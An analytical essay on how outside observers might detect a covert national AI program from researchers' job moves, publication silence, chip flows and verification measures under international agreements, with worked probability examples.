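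Others repeated the search on a larger scale. A group called Transparency Toolkit built a database of 27,000 intelligence workers' profiles. According to Sophos' *Database taps LinkedIn, serves up profiles of 27,000 SIGINT workers*, the group compared which skills and program names people listed together, and drew conclusions about programs that had not come up anywhere else. iTnews' *What LinkedIn says about NSA spy programs* describes a simple count of code words, in which XKeyscore, the agency's system for searching internet traffic, came first by a wide margin. Some of the words in capital letters were ordinary commercial software, according to Gizmodo's *Job Networking Site LinkedIn Filled With Secret NSA Program Names*. ArcMap, one of the 23 tools on the profile, is a mapping program that many city planners use.

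The method worked because a leak had supplied the first code words to search for. The analysts had listed these tools because they wanted other jobs, so this kind of evidence tends to appear when people are leaving a program, perhaps years after it began. A new AI laboratory with no former employees and no leaked name would probably have gone unnoticed.

Job advertisements appear before anyone changes jobs, and an employer that needs a rare skill has to describe it. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, covers openings at six companies. ByteDance wanted someone to speed up its models using CUDA, the software for programming Nvidia's chips, so it was evidently still running models on Nvidia hardware. Another ByteDance advertisement gave priority to people who knew Ascend and Cambricon, two Chinese lines of chips.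 DeepSeek advertised a data center job in Inner Mongolia, and MiniMax and Moonshot wanted people to help them build or buy their own data centers. The advertisements did not show how much computing capacity any of the companies had or how close they were to doing without Nvidia, and they did not mention renting computers abroad.

Location may be the most useful detail in a job posting for finding a hidden program. Of the postings that gave a location, 93 percent named Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai, so a job anywhere else stands out. An unfamiliar employer seeking CUDA specialists in a remote province would be worth a closer look, though it might only be building a data center where electricity is cheap.

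Peterson and colleagues found very few advertisements for AI jobs from the Chinese military. They started with 6.8 million postings on four Chinese job boards between April and July 2021 and narrowed them to 58,229 technical AI jobs. The military had placed two of these, both from a research institute in Nanjing that wanted an image-processing engineer and someone to design drone airframes. Nine universities with close ties to the defense sector had placed another 79, but only six of those came from a main campus. Beihang University, in Beijing, advertised 30 jobs, none of them in Beijing. Fourteen were at an institute in Kunming, in the far southwest.

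Two job advertisements were a very poor measure of the PLA's interest in AI. Peterson and colleagues think the PLA mostly recruits in other ways, such as through defense job boards, university fairs and internal channels. It can also transfer people it already employs. Huang reported in the South China Morning Post that the PLA had gathered 120 researchers from across the armed forces at its Academy of Military Science to work on military uses of AI and quantum technology. More than 95 percent had doctorates. The army's own newspaper announced this transfer, which could not have been found in job advertisements.

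### Programs that recruit in public

The US government has announced some programs publicly, so they need no detection. In June 2025 the Army set up Detachment 201, a reserve unit for technology executives, and swore in four from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab as lieutenant colonels. That November, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order, putting the Department of Energy in charge of building a shared AI platform for science from its laboratories' supercomputers and data. In December the federal personnel office announced the US Tech Force, which aimed to recruit about 1,000 technologists to work in government agencies for two years, with technology companies as partners.

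These programs make a hidden one harder to find, because there is now an ordinary explanation for an engineer leaving a company for a federal agency. The Department of Energy's laboratories also do classified work on nuclear weapons, so a secret AI team there could hire people in the name of the Genesis Mission. Participants in the 2019 forum discussion imagined a moon base serving as a similar cover.

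Detachment 201 also shows that a job history may reveal little. Its members, four executives, kept their company jobs and agreed to serve part-time. If the Army had not announced their names, an outsider tracking employers would have seen no change.

### How many people leave anyway

To judge whether unusually many people have left for unknown destinations, an observer needs to know how many leave in a normal year, and in AI that number is high.

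The *State of Talent Report* (2026), from the venture capital firm SignalFire, reports attrition of about 9 percent among engineers at 12 large technology companies. Recent hires at AI laboratories leave faster. According to the previous year's edition, cited in Fortune (2025), Anthropic had kept 80 percent of the people it hired over two years, DeepMind 78 percent and OpenAI 67 percent.

Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports newer figures from the British firm Zeki Data, which tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, and OpenAI hired 5.7. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

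These ratios do not say directly what share of the staff leaves, but growth figures make an estimate possible. If a company hires r people for each one who leaves, and its staff grows by a fraction g in a year, then

leavers ÷ staff at the start of the year = g ÷ (r − 1)

OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97 percent a year, which gives 0.97 ÷ 4.7, or 21 percent. Anthropic's has grown by 152 percent a year, which gives 7 percent. Because both companies grew so much during the year, the figures are lower as a share of average staff, at about 14 and 4 percent. These figures are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years and the ratios are for 2025. SignalFire's figure of 9 percent falls between them.

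A count of departures can look alarming until it is compared with normal turnover. Zeki found that 13 of the 29 people named as authors on the 2021 AlphaFold2 paper had left DeepMind, which Nolan calls heavy losses. But if 9 percent of a group leaves each year, 38 percent will have left after five years, or 11 of the 29. The two extra departures could easily be due to chance. The exits stood out because they included John Jumper, who had won a Nobel Prize for the work, and because two colleagues soon followed him to Anthropic.

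Now suppose that 9 percent of Zeki's 20,900 people leave in a year, about 1,900, and that outsiders cannot find out where a tenth of them went. The tenth is a guess. A secret project that recruited from this group and gave its recruits no cover story would change the count as follows:

| Secret recruits in a year | Leavers with no known destination | Share of these who are secret recruits |
|---|---|---|
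| 0 | 190 | 0 percent |
| 30 | 220 | 14 percent |
| 100 | 290 | 34 percent |
| 300 | 490 | 61 percent |

If people left independently of one another, the usual 190 departures a year would vary by about 14, the square root of 190. An extra 300 would be obvious and an extra 30 would be easy to miss. The real variation is larger because people don't leave independently. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, describes researchers who set up their own companies and bring some of their friends with them.

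The count becomes more useful with time, because someone whose next job is still unknown after two years is much more interesting than someone who left last month. In the summer of 2026 Lilian Weng announced that she was leaving Thinking Machines Lab, which she had helped to found, and days later The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI. Most well-known people reappear nearly as quickly, because their new employers want to publicize the hire. A founder may keep quiet for a year while she builds something, but eventually she has to raise money and hire.

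Counting people who leave for unknown destinations does not work if a secret program hires through a cover employer, because every recruit then has a known destination. An observer could look instead for companies that keep hiring experienced people but have no product, customers or papers, although a few of these will always be badly run startups.

### Skills that leave together

Besides researchers, a laboratory training a leading model needs engineers who can keep a training run going across thousands of chips, others who can keep the chips working, and people who can protect the trained model. If one person from each of these three groups leaves the same company within weeks, that is stronger evidence of a secret program than three departures from one team.

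Suppose a company employs 40 people in large-scale training, 30 in chip operations and 20 in security. As before, 9 percent leave in a year and a tenth of those give no destination. The chance that at least one person leaves for an unknown destination in a given quarter is 8.6 percent for training, 6.5 percent for chip operations and 4.4 percent for security. The chance that all three groups lose someone this way in the same quarter is the product, about 1 in 4,000. An observer who watched ten such companies for a year would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing this by coincidence.

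When several senior people leave a company at once, coincidence is a poor explanation, but a new company is a very good one, because its founders need the same mix of people as a national project. In August 2026, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left to found a startup called Discovery Loop with three colleagues: Sanjay Ghemawat, with whom he had designed much of Google's computing infrastructure, and the AI researchers Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. If the four had given no reason for leaving, their departures would have looked like the start of a national project.

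Security staff may be the best way to tell a secret program from a startup. A startup of 20 people needs someone to protect its computers, but it rarely needs anyone who has run a classified building or managed clearances. If people with that background leave defense contractors just as training engineers leave AI companies, and neither group names a destination, a startup becomes a less likely explanation. But the security staff may have gone to established AI companies, some of which are hiring such people to guard against spies.

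The observer also has to find out who has which skills, and job titles often don't help because many AI companies call almost everyone a "member of technical staff". Papers, patents and old profiles can show some people's skills, mainly those who have been in the field for a while.

A shortage of one skill is easier to measure but also easier to misread. In the year to August 2026, 19.2 percent of the people who left DeepMind specialized in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound, compared with 15.6 percent of those who joined. DeepMind's competitors probably recruited these specialists, since 60 percent of everyone who left went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, but a foreign analyst might wonder whether someone else was hiring them.

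### Gaps in the records

Most of these figures come from public profiles, and LinkedIn is a poor source for China. It closed its Chinese social network in 2021 and, in 2023, closed the job-search app that had replaced it. Chinese professionals use domestic services such as Maimai, which foreign researchers find harder to search. A method that works for companies in San Francisco may therefore fail for DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou.

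Even where nearly everyone has a LinkedIn profile, the profiles may not show important job moves. SignalFire left Meta out of its comparison of AI laboratories because LinkedIn does not list the company's AI division separately. An engineer who moves from Meta's advertising business to its superintelligence team still has the same employer. Many people also take months to update their profiles, or never do. This helps a secret employer, because a recruit who leaves a profile unchanged appears not to have moved, while deleting it attracts attention.

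Job advertisements have the opposite problem, because some are for jobs that do not exist. Companies leave old notices up, collect applications for later or want to look as if they are growing. Other advertisements each cover many jobs. Wu and colleagues found only 47 openings at DeepSeek in June 2026, yet its list of contributors in research and engineering grew by 195 between June and September. Even if some of the people added were not new, the number of advertisements was a poor guide to hiring.

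National totals of AI job postings are weaker evidence. He (2026), citing Maimai's figures, reported that AI job postings in China in January and February were about 12 times as numerous as a year earlier. Global Times' *Chinese tech giants widen AI talent hunt* (2026) gives an increase of 12.4 percent for the second quarter. The two figures cover different months and may be based on different definitions of an AI job. A few hundred extra postings from a military laboratory would not be noticeable in either.

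Recruits without a track record are also hard to detect. The six companies that Wu and colleagues studied asked for an average of 1.6 years of experience, compared with 5.5 at American laboratories, and nearly a fifth of their engineering openings were for students and new graduates. A secret Chinese program could hire the same way. Its recruits would not be leaving other jobs, so an observer who tracks known researchers would not see anyone disappear.

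### Scientists removed from the academy lists

In mid-March 2026 the names of three defense scientists disappeared from the public list of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. *PLA Watch #18* (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026) describes them as specialists in radar and electronic systems, nuclear engineering, and missile guidance. Two days later the Chinese Academy of Sciences' website no longer had a profile of Yang Wei, the chief designer of the J-20 fighter.

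Morris and colleagues connect the removal of the four with a widening series of investigations into people who develop China's weapons, rather than with a move to secret work. At least nine members of the national academies have lost their titles in recent years. Later that March, a court gave Tan Ruisong, a former chairman of the state aircraft maker AVIC, a suspended death sentence in a corruption case that included bribery and embezzlement.

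Removal from such a list should make it seem less likely that someone has joined a secret program, because it draws attention to them and takes away an honor. Anyone running a secret program who needed their help would have no reason to do either. During the Second World War, Germany left its physicists' names in the lecture lists.

The period before a removal is harder to interpret. Yang had reportedly not appeared in public for over a year when his profile was removed. An observer during that year would have known only that a leading aircraft designer was missing, and could reasonably have guessed that he was working on a secret new aircraft. The missing person's role is some help, because corruption investigators tend to look at people who control contracts, budgets and appointments, whereas an AI project would mostly want engineers who control none of these. A purge is therefore the better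 explanation if the missing people are directors in their sixties, but probably not if they are thirty-year-olds who train models.

### When nobody moves

Job histories are no help if the state takes charge of a company and leaves its staff in place. Military work routinely reaches companies without anyone changing jobs. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counts 2,857 AI contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 organizations, fewer than two each on average. Probasco and colleagues found that most of the PLA's requests for AI had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which leaves little time to assemble a new team. The requests were also surprisingly explicit about sensitive capabilities, probably because the PLA wanted offers from commercial firms outside the traditional defense industry. A government that had already chosen its company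 would not need to publish such requests.

Security measures could still reveal a secret project. Harris and Harris, who interviewed more than 100 specialists and want the United States to prepare for a national project, describe what they think protecting one would require. Investigators would ask employees where their relatives live and where they have traveled, and check the answers. The project would continuously monitor its staff's communications and might require them to hand over personal phones and laptops for review. Because the ordinary process for a Top Secret clearance is too slow, the government would need a better one, and probably an executive order allowing companies to hire and dismiss people based on the results.

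Several of these measures would be hard to conceal from outsiders. A company that has never asked for security clearances might start mentioning them in advertisements for ordinary research jobs. One such advertisement is weak evidence, since any firm that sells software to the military needs some cleared staff. Military sales are a much weaker explanation if every opening on the team that trains the main model requires a clearance.

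The departure of foreign staff would be more conspicuous. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, half of them born abroad, and dismisses the fifth of that half who fail the new checks. Then 100 foreign-born researchers would leave within a few months, compared with about 11 in a normal quarter at 9 percent annual turnover. They would also be free to talk, and some would be angry. Harris and Harris acknowledge that a national project would have to decide what to do with researchers who don't pass. They suggest making it easier to hire foreigners under a program that gives them limited access at US national laboratories, which would reduce the number of dismissals. A company could also keep the rejected researchers on its payroll and move them to harmless work, in which case outsiders might see nothing. New visa rules could cause a similar exodus, but they would affect every company that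 employs foreigners.

Officials on site are the most direct sign and the hardest for outsiders to detect. Their presence also means different things in different countries. A state-backed investor has held 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary since 2021 and can appoint one of its three directors, so an official at a board meeting there would not indicate a change. In the United States, OpenAI publicly announced in 2024 that Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, was joining its board. Serving officers with permanent desks beside the people who decide what to train next would be stronger evidence, but an outsider would almost certainly have to learn of them from somebody who works there.

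## Combining weak indicators into a probability

Two worked examples show how much evidence weak signs such as missing papers and missed conferences can provide together, and how easily an observer can overrate them. All the inputs are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Counting silent researchers

Suppose an observer follows a large group of AI researchers and counts how many stop publishing each year.

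| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Researchers in the group | 5,000 |
| Share who fall silent in a normal year | 20 percent |
| Researchers recruited by the secret project | 150 |
| Share of recruits who fall silent | 90 percent |
| Typical yearly variation in the normal share | None at first, then 5 percentage points |

In a normal year, 1,000 people stop publishing. If the project exists, 135 of its 150 recruits stop publishing, but 30 of the 150 would have stopped anyway. The project therefore adds 105 people, which raises the expected count to 1,105.

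Whether anyone would notice the extra 105 depends on how much the count varies without a project. If each researcher independently has a 20 percent chance of falling silent, the standard deviation, a measure of typical distance from the average, is √(5,000 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 28 people. The extra 105 are 3.7 standard deviations, a rise that chance alone would produce about one year in 10,000.

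This calculation unrealistically assumes that the normal share is exactly 20 percent every year. The normal share shifts when companies tighten their rules, conferences move their deadlines, or databases lose records. If this baseline drift is typically five percentage points from year to year, it alone changes the count by 250 people. Together with chance, this gives a standard deviation of √(28² + 250²), or about 252. The extra 105 people are then only 0.4 standard deviations above the expected count, too few to distinguish from normal variation.

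Suppose the observer started at a 5 percent probability of a project and then counted 1,105 silent researchers. Assume that the count follows a normal distribution and that the only alternative to "no project" is a project of this size. Without drift in the normal rate, the likelihood ratio is nearly 1,000, which raises the estimate to 98 percent. With drift, the ratio is 1.09 and the estimate stays barely above 5 percent. For the project to stand out by even two standard deviations, the normal rate would have to stay within about 0.9 percentage points of its average in a typical year.

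Following more researchers doesn't solve this problem. Chance variation grows with the square root of the group's size, but drift grows in proportion to it, so the count for a group of 50,000 would drift by 2,500 people. A shorter list helps more, if it includes the project's recruits. If the observer could list 500 specialists who included all 150 recruits, then with the same rates, chance and drift together would vary the count by about 27 people. The project would still add 105, or almost four standard deviations. If only half of the recruits were on the list, it would add about two standard deviations.

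The short list also makes it easier to tell who the recruits are. In the group of 5,000, recruits would be only 135 of the 1,105 silent people, or 12 percent, even if the observer were certain that the project exists. Among the 500 specialists, about two-thirds of the silent people would be recruits.

### Three indicators with one cause

Suppose the observer sees that a country's AI laboratories are publishing fewer papers on a sensitive topic, their researchers have started missing foreign conferences, and staff are removing details of their work from public profiles. Assume that these changes have likelihood ratios of 2, 1.5 and 2, and that the probability of a secret program was 5 percent beforehand, or odds of 1 to 19.

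If the changes are independent, the observer can apply Bayes' rule by multiplying the ratios. Their product is 6, so the odds become 6 to 19, a probability of 24 percent. Independence here means that, with a program or without one, the occurrence of some changes would not affect the probability of the others.

The three changes are probably not independent. A government worried about spies might order laboratories to check papers before publication, approve foreign trips and clean up staff profiles. Suppose half of the countries with a secret program have such a policy, only 20 percent of the others do, and the policy always produces all three changes. Suppose also that, without the policy, papers and profiles each change in 9 percent of cases and travel changes in 29 percent. Each change by itself then has the ratio given above. But all three almost never happen together without the policy,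 so an observer who sees all three learns little more than that the policy exists. The policy is 2.5 times as common in countries with a program, so the joint ratio is about 2.5 and the final probability is about 12 percent.

| Change | Ratio by itself | Probability if independent | Ratio after the changes above it | Probability if one policy is behind all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer papers on the topic | 2 | 10 percent | 2 | 10 percent |
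| Missed conferences | 1.5 | 14 percent | 1.16 | 11 percent |
| Stripped profiles | 2 | 24 percent | 1.07 | 12 percent |

The missing papers already make the policy likely, so the observer should expect missed conferences whether or not there is a program. The ratio for conferences therefore falls from 1.5 to 1.16. Once the observer has accounted for the papers and conferences, the profiles add almost nothing.

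Whether indicators are independent therefore matters more than how many there are. Ten independent indicators with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would multiply the odds by about 58, and two with a ratio of 2 each would multiply them by 4. Indicators produced by this one policy could not multiply the odds by more than 2.5, even if there were a hundred of them.

If an observer counted each outlet that repeated Bloomberg's story about executives' families as a separate source, they would likewise be multiplying by the same likelihood ratio repeatedly.

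The answer also depends heavily on the initial estimate of 5 percent. If the observer had started at 1 percent, the independent ratios would give 6 percent and the dependent ones 2.5 percent. Starting at 20 percent, the results would be 60 and 38 percent.

There is no good record from which to take a starting probability, but forecasters can state their judgment explicitly. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. On average, they gave a 34 percent chance that a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. A project counted as government-led if the government decides whether to start and stop training and obtains the final model for its own purposes.

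That figure includes government-led projects that are public, so it is not a prior probability for a secret program. If one in seven such projects were secret (another invented number), the chance of a secret project winning would be about 5 percent. That estimate still leaves out secret projects that come second or never get far, which an observer might also care about.

### Searching until something looks odd

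Suppose an observer follows 20 research topics in 30 countries, making 600 comparisons a year, and flags any fall in publication so large that chance would produce it only 1 percent of the time. If there are no secret programs and the comparisons are independent, about six will still raise a flag, and the chance of at least one is 99.8 percent. Reporting only the most striking fall can therefore badly mislead the reader, even if the report says accurately that it had a 1 percent chance of happening.

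A stricter threshold reduces false flags but misses more programs. To keep the chance of any false flag in a year at 5 percent, the observer can divide 5 percent by the 600 comparisons, a method known as the Bonferroni correction. The observer then flags only a fall that chance would produce about once in 12,000 comparisons. A project that stands out by 3.7 standard deviations, like the one in the count without drift, would be flagged 92 percent of the time under the original rule but only about half the time under the stricter one.

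The correction works only if observers know how many comparisons there were, and they often don't keep count. They look at papers, then at conference programs, then at a laboratory's job advertisements, and remember whatever seemed strange. Even real events can form a misleading pattern. CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026), by William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, discusses local resistance to American data centers, which some people have linked to Chinese influence campaigns, and allegations that a suspected Chinese operative targeted Nvidia's chief executive. Hannas and Chang write that these episodes are not evidence of a coordinated Chinese campaign.

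One remedy is for the observer to write down, before looking at the year's data, which topics, which people and what size of change would count. Anything unexpected can go on next year's list, because a chance fluctuation will usually have disappeared by then, while a secret program will probably still be keeping its researchers quiet.

Comparison groups help with drift. Suppose the observer also follows 5,000 similar researchers in other countries, and the gap between the two groups' normal rates typically varies by only one percentage point, or 50 people. Allowing for chance in both groups, the difference between their counts has a standard deviation of about 64, so the 105 extra people amount to 1.6 standard deviations instead of 0.4. That is still not enough for an alarm. The improvement also depends on finding researchers who face the same commercial pressures and publish at the same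 conferences, in countries that don't have secret projects themselves.

Writing down rival hypotheses also helps, because the likelihood ratio depends on them. Suppose a pattern of silence has a 60 percent chance of appearing if there is a secret program and a 5 percent chance if nothing unusual is happening. An observer who considers only these two possibilities gets a ratio of 12. But suppose that, if there is no program, there is a 30 percent chance that companies have tightened their commercial secrecy, which would also produce the pattern 60 percent of the time. The chance of seeing the pattern without a program is then 0.7 × 5 percent + 0.3 × 60 percent, or 21.5 percent, and the ratio falls to 2.8.

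The list of possible explanations should include "something nobody has thought of" and give it a probability. The skeptics who studied the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk had about 20 explanations, but apparently none was right.

For each hypothesis, the observer should also write down what would count against it. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* speculates that a large military site could hide a data center campus for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. It acknowledges that a preliminary, non-specialist review found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that a government committed to such a program would try to conceal it. That is a reasonable point, but finding nothing should still make the hypothesis a little less likely. If the review would miss a hidden campus 70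 percent of the time, and would find nothing 99 percent of the time when there was no campus, then finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of about 0.7.

Finally, an observer needs a record of past warnings, including the uneventful ones that histories of intelligence leave out. An office that has issued 100 warnings, each with a stated probability of 20 percent, should expect about 20 to be right. If it has confirmed four and ruled out 90, at most ten can be right, and its analysts should lower their future estimates.

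### Evidence that would count for more

Observers can allow for dependence by judging each new sign in light of the earlier ones:

joint ratio = ratio of the first sign × ratio of the second sign, given the first

A second sign adds the most evidence when innocent explanations for the first would not also explain the second. Suppose 12 university researchers all stop publishing on a topic they share but continue to publish on others. Assume this would happen 40 percent of the time with a secret program and 10 percent without one, a ratio of 4. Eight of the 12 then move to a city with no AI industry. Assume that, once the researchers had stopped publishing on the topic, this would happen 20 percent of the time with a program and 2 percent without one, a ratio of 10. Multiplying the two ratios gives 40, which would raise a 5 percent probability of a secret program to 68 percent.

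The overlap matters because the same eight researchers moved to the remote city and stopped publishing on the topic. A new campus might explain the move, but it would give them no reason to drop one topic. Commercial secrecy could explain why they stopped publishing on it, but companies rarely move staff to places far from other companies. If eight other researchers had moved instead, each event would have its own ordinary explanation and the ratio would be much lower.

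A human source could add more evidence than any number of further gaps in the literature. Mulligan argues that human sources will become more important as AI makes technical intelligence cheap and fills the world with disinformation and noise. This seems likely to apply to publication records too, since a state could pad them with AI-written papers. But the observer has to know how the source learned about the program. A technician who has worked in the building provides new evidence, while an academic who suspects a secret laboratory because several colleagues have stopped publishing only repeats what the observer already knew.

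Physical evidence has a similar advantage, because a rule about papers and travel can't create a building or a shipment of chips. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research organization C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. The routes include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. If records showed that a university had acquired such chips just as its drone-control specialists stopped publishing on the subject, the observer would have two signs from separate sources.

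Smuggled chips alone are poor evidence of a secret state program, because there are so many of them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total computing capacity. Much of this presumably serves companies that could not buy the chips legally. A buyer with no visible use for so many chips, or a power line to a site that is supposed to be a warehouse, would be stronger evidence.

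### The cost of being wrong

A probability of 12 percent could justify a response or be far too low for one, depending on what the response is. Let F be the cost of responding when there is no program, and M the cost of failing to respond when there is one. If a response would prevent the harm completely, it is worthwhile when the probability of a program is higher than

F ÷ (F + M)

If missing a program is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 10 percent, so an estimate of 12 percent is enough. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. Looking again at the satellite pictures or asking an ally takes so little effort that it could make sense at 1 or 2 percent.

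Military action is at the other extreme. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a report by a former Obama-era national security adviser about preventing China from reaching AGI. He wants the United States to start preparing drills in response to China's AI development. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) calls striking Chinese data centers a mad proposal. According to its headline, the expert says America should bomb them, but according to Wilkins, he says it is time to consider it. The proposal does not depend on finding a secret program, but if governments have such plans ready, a mistaken belief that a rival is about to succeed could start a war. If the probability of a secret program is 24 percent, the higher of the two results from the three-indicator example, an attack would hit a country without one about three times in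 four.

A false alarm can also do great damage even if it doesn't lead to an attack. Suppose one country wrongly concludes that another has a secret program and starts its own. It tells its researchers to stop traveling and publishing. The other country's analysts notice, correctly conclude that a program exists, and recommend starting one in response. The original suspicion is now true, and someone reviewing past alarms might count it as a success. Fear of a German atomic bomb that did not exist helped start the American bomb project in the 1940s.

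Missing a program could be worse, because the state running it might gain a military advantage before anyone could respond, or lose control of a system that no outsider knew existed. The harm depends partly on how quickly a hidden project could overtake public ones, since a slow project leaves more time to correct the mistake.

### How the Plan A authors estimate covert projects

The most detailed recent attempt to estimate this is *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centers. *AI 2040* calls this course Plan A and presents it mainly as a recommendation. To judge whether such a deal could survive cheating, it estimates how many chips a government could hide, but not how many researchers.

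In the scenario Hamamoto (2026) describes in *What Is AI 2040?*, the search for hidden chips starts with companies declaring large purchases. Within a year, inspectors have accounted for every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. They cannot trace about 1 percent of sales. Analysts use satellite images to find data centers that hold half of the untraced chips, and governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who reveals the rest. By the end of the first year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent.

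One percent of the total is still a lot of compute. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001 percent, then 1 percent is 2.8 million, more than four times Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled into China through 2025.

A reader commenting on *Plan A* (2026), a follow-up post with suggestions for further work, quotes the scenario team's estimate of how much of the world's AI computing capacity China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. For a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal, the 80 percent confidence range is 0.1 to 1.4 percent, a 14-fold spread. The estimate also assumes that the United States carries out the policies competently.

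Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario but is not a listed author, gives slightly different figures in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He writes that the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The team calculates that if China used the other 1.5 percent to train the most dangerous military AI it could, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, similarly report that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the authors overwhelmingly expect a covert Chinese project to fail if the verification measures work as planned.

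The team is less sure of the modeling behind this. In the follow-up post, it writes that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it is still substantially uncertain, and it thinks more work could significantly improve the analysis. When a reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post proposed destroying the entire chip supply chain, a team member worried that a project with 100,000 hidden chips might then matter more, because nobody else would be advancing. The team had modeled similar situations, but the member did not think the outcome was "obvious either way".

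Readers of the launch post disagreed about how likely a government would be to start a secret project, which none of these figures measures. The reader who wanted to dismantle the supply chain thought neither the United States nor China would try, because both would be afraid of AI and would expect to be caught. He put the chance that spies would discover such a project at over 70 percent. Another reader replied that each country could always gain power by building a somewhat stronger AI than the deal allowed, no matter how dangerous both thought AI was. An observer's starting probability might be well below 5 percent if they find the first argument convincing, or well above it if they prefer the second.

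The estimate of more than a decade is the most useful for weighing the two errors. If it is right, an observer who puts the probability of a secret project at 12 percent can wait for another year of data before recommending anything drastic. But the estimate applies only after inspectors have found nearly all the chips, and the authors put the chance that Plan A happens at 3 to 15 percent. Without the deal, a secret project could have far more than 1.5 percent of the world's computing capacity, and a year's delay could be much more dangerous.

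## Watching researchers under an international AI agreement

An observer who has only researchers' published papers and missed trips as evidence usually has nobody to ask about them. Under an international agreement limiting AI, each government could ask where the other's researchers are and expect an answer.

Governments' answers would make the same signs more informative. In an earlier example, 90 percent of researchers in a secret program missed every foreign conference in a year, compared with 20 percent of other researchers, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Suppose governments have to explain such absences with something the observer can check, such as confirmation from a new employer. If they can do this for nine-tenths of the absent researchers outside the program but only a third of those in it, 2 percent of researchers outside the program and 60 percent of those in it would have unexplained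 absences, a ratio of 30.

A refusal to answer would also become informative under an agreement. No government today has to tell a rival where its engineers are, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the parties to an agreement could define a failure to cooperate as a violation in itself. However, the other government can learn from each question what the observer has noticed and which cover story needs more work.

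### What the proposals ask for

Most proposals for AI agreements concentrate on chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them and lists the methods each would use to find hidden computing facilities. Few of these proposals would track researchers' jobs.

| Method | Proposals that include it, of eight |
|---|---|
| Satellite surveillance | 6 |
| Whistleblower protections | 5 |
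| Human intelligence and interviews | 4 |
| Monitoring researchers' employment | 2 |

Aaron Scher co-wrote both proposals that include employment monitoring, so they are not independent. The older one, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, has one short entry on such monitoring, which mentions "various measures" without describing any. The newer one, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, covers researchers in Article IX.

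Article IX would have each country set up an agency that knows the researchers whose work borders on forbidden topics. The agency would explain the limits to them, punish violations, and give people a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident. An international body would check the results. It could arrange for American and Chinese officials to interview people who used to do restricted research or now work close to it. It could also monitor where these people work and place auditors inside high-risk organizations, such as former AI laboratories. The model for employment monitoring is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs and in touch with foreign colleagues.

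Scher's 2026 catalog of 28 mechanisms is broader. Eight concern covert projects, 12 organizations that have declared themselves, and five the use of known chips, while three aim to stop dangerous AI systems and methods from spreading. For covert projects, he puts whistleblowers first and intelligence gathering second. Agencies could intercept the communications of known high-risk groups, search financial records for chip rentals or hiring, and talk to people close to the researchers. To find unknown groups, they would start by working out who was likely to do forbidden research. Scher would also borrow the monitoring of published papers from nuclear inspectors. He expects it to work mainly against people who break the rules openly, for instance because they object to the ban on principle.

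He also suggests sting operations, in which officials pretend to recruit for a secret project and see who accepts. These could mislead other observers. If 50 researchers receive an offer and some of them talk about it, a foreign intelligence service may hear of the project and think it is real.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence work. It treats open-source intelligence, including news reports and social media posts, only as a supplement, because a careful state could evade it. Public records would still be important if a government had to send its relevant AI staff to meet inspectors, because the government might leave some out or send impostors. Inspectors could compare the people who turn up with publication records and social media profiles, and check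 that they know what someone in their job should know.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points out that rewards for whistleblowers may achieve little if a state can physically or digitally stop employees from contacting the inspectors. Regular meetings are meant to solve this problem. If every relevant employee has to visit the inspectors' office regularly, and all the visits last equally long, the state can't tell from the visits who has informed on it.

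The proposals differ on who should be present when researchers are interviewed. The draft treaty would let the researcher's own government oversee an interview to prevent misconduct by the foreign interviewers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls for interviews in neutral locations with guarantees of privacy and safety. An engineer is unlikely to reveal a secret project while an official from her own government is listening, so the second arrangement should produce better evidence. It would also be harder to negotiate. China, for example, reportedly requires leading AI experts to get approval before traveling abroad, and it would have to let them attend interviews in a place such as Geneva.

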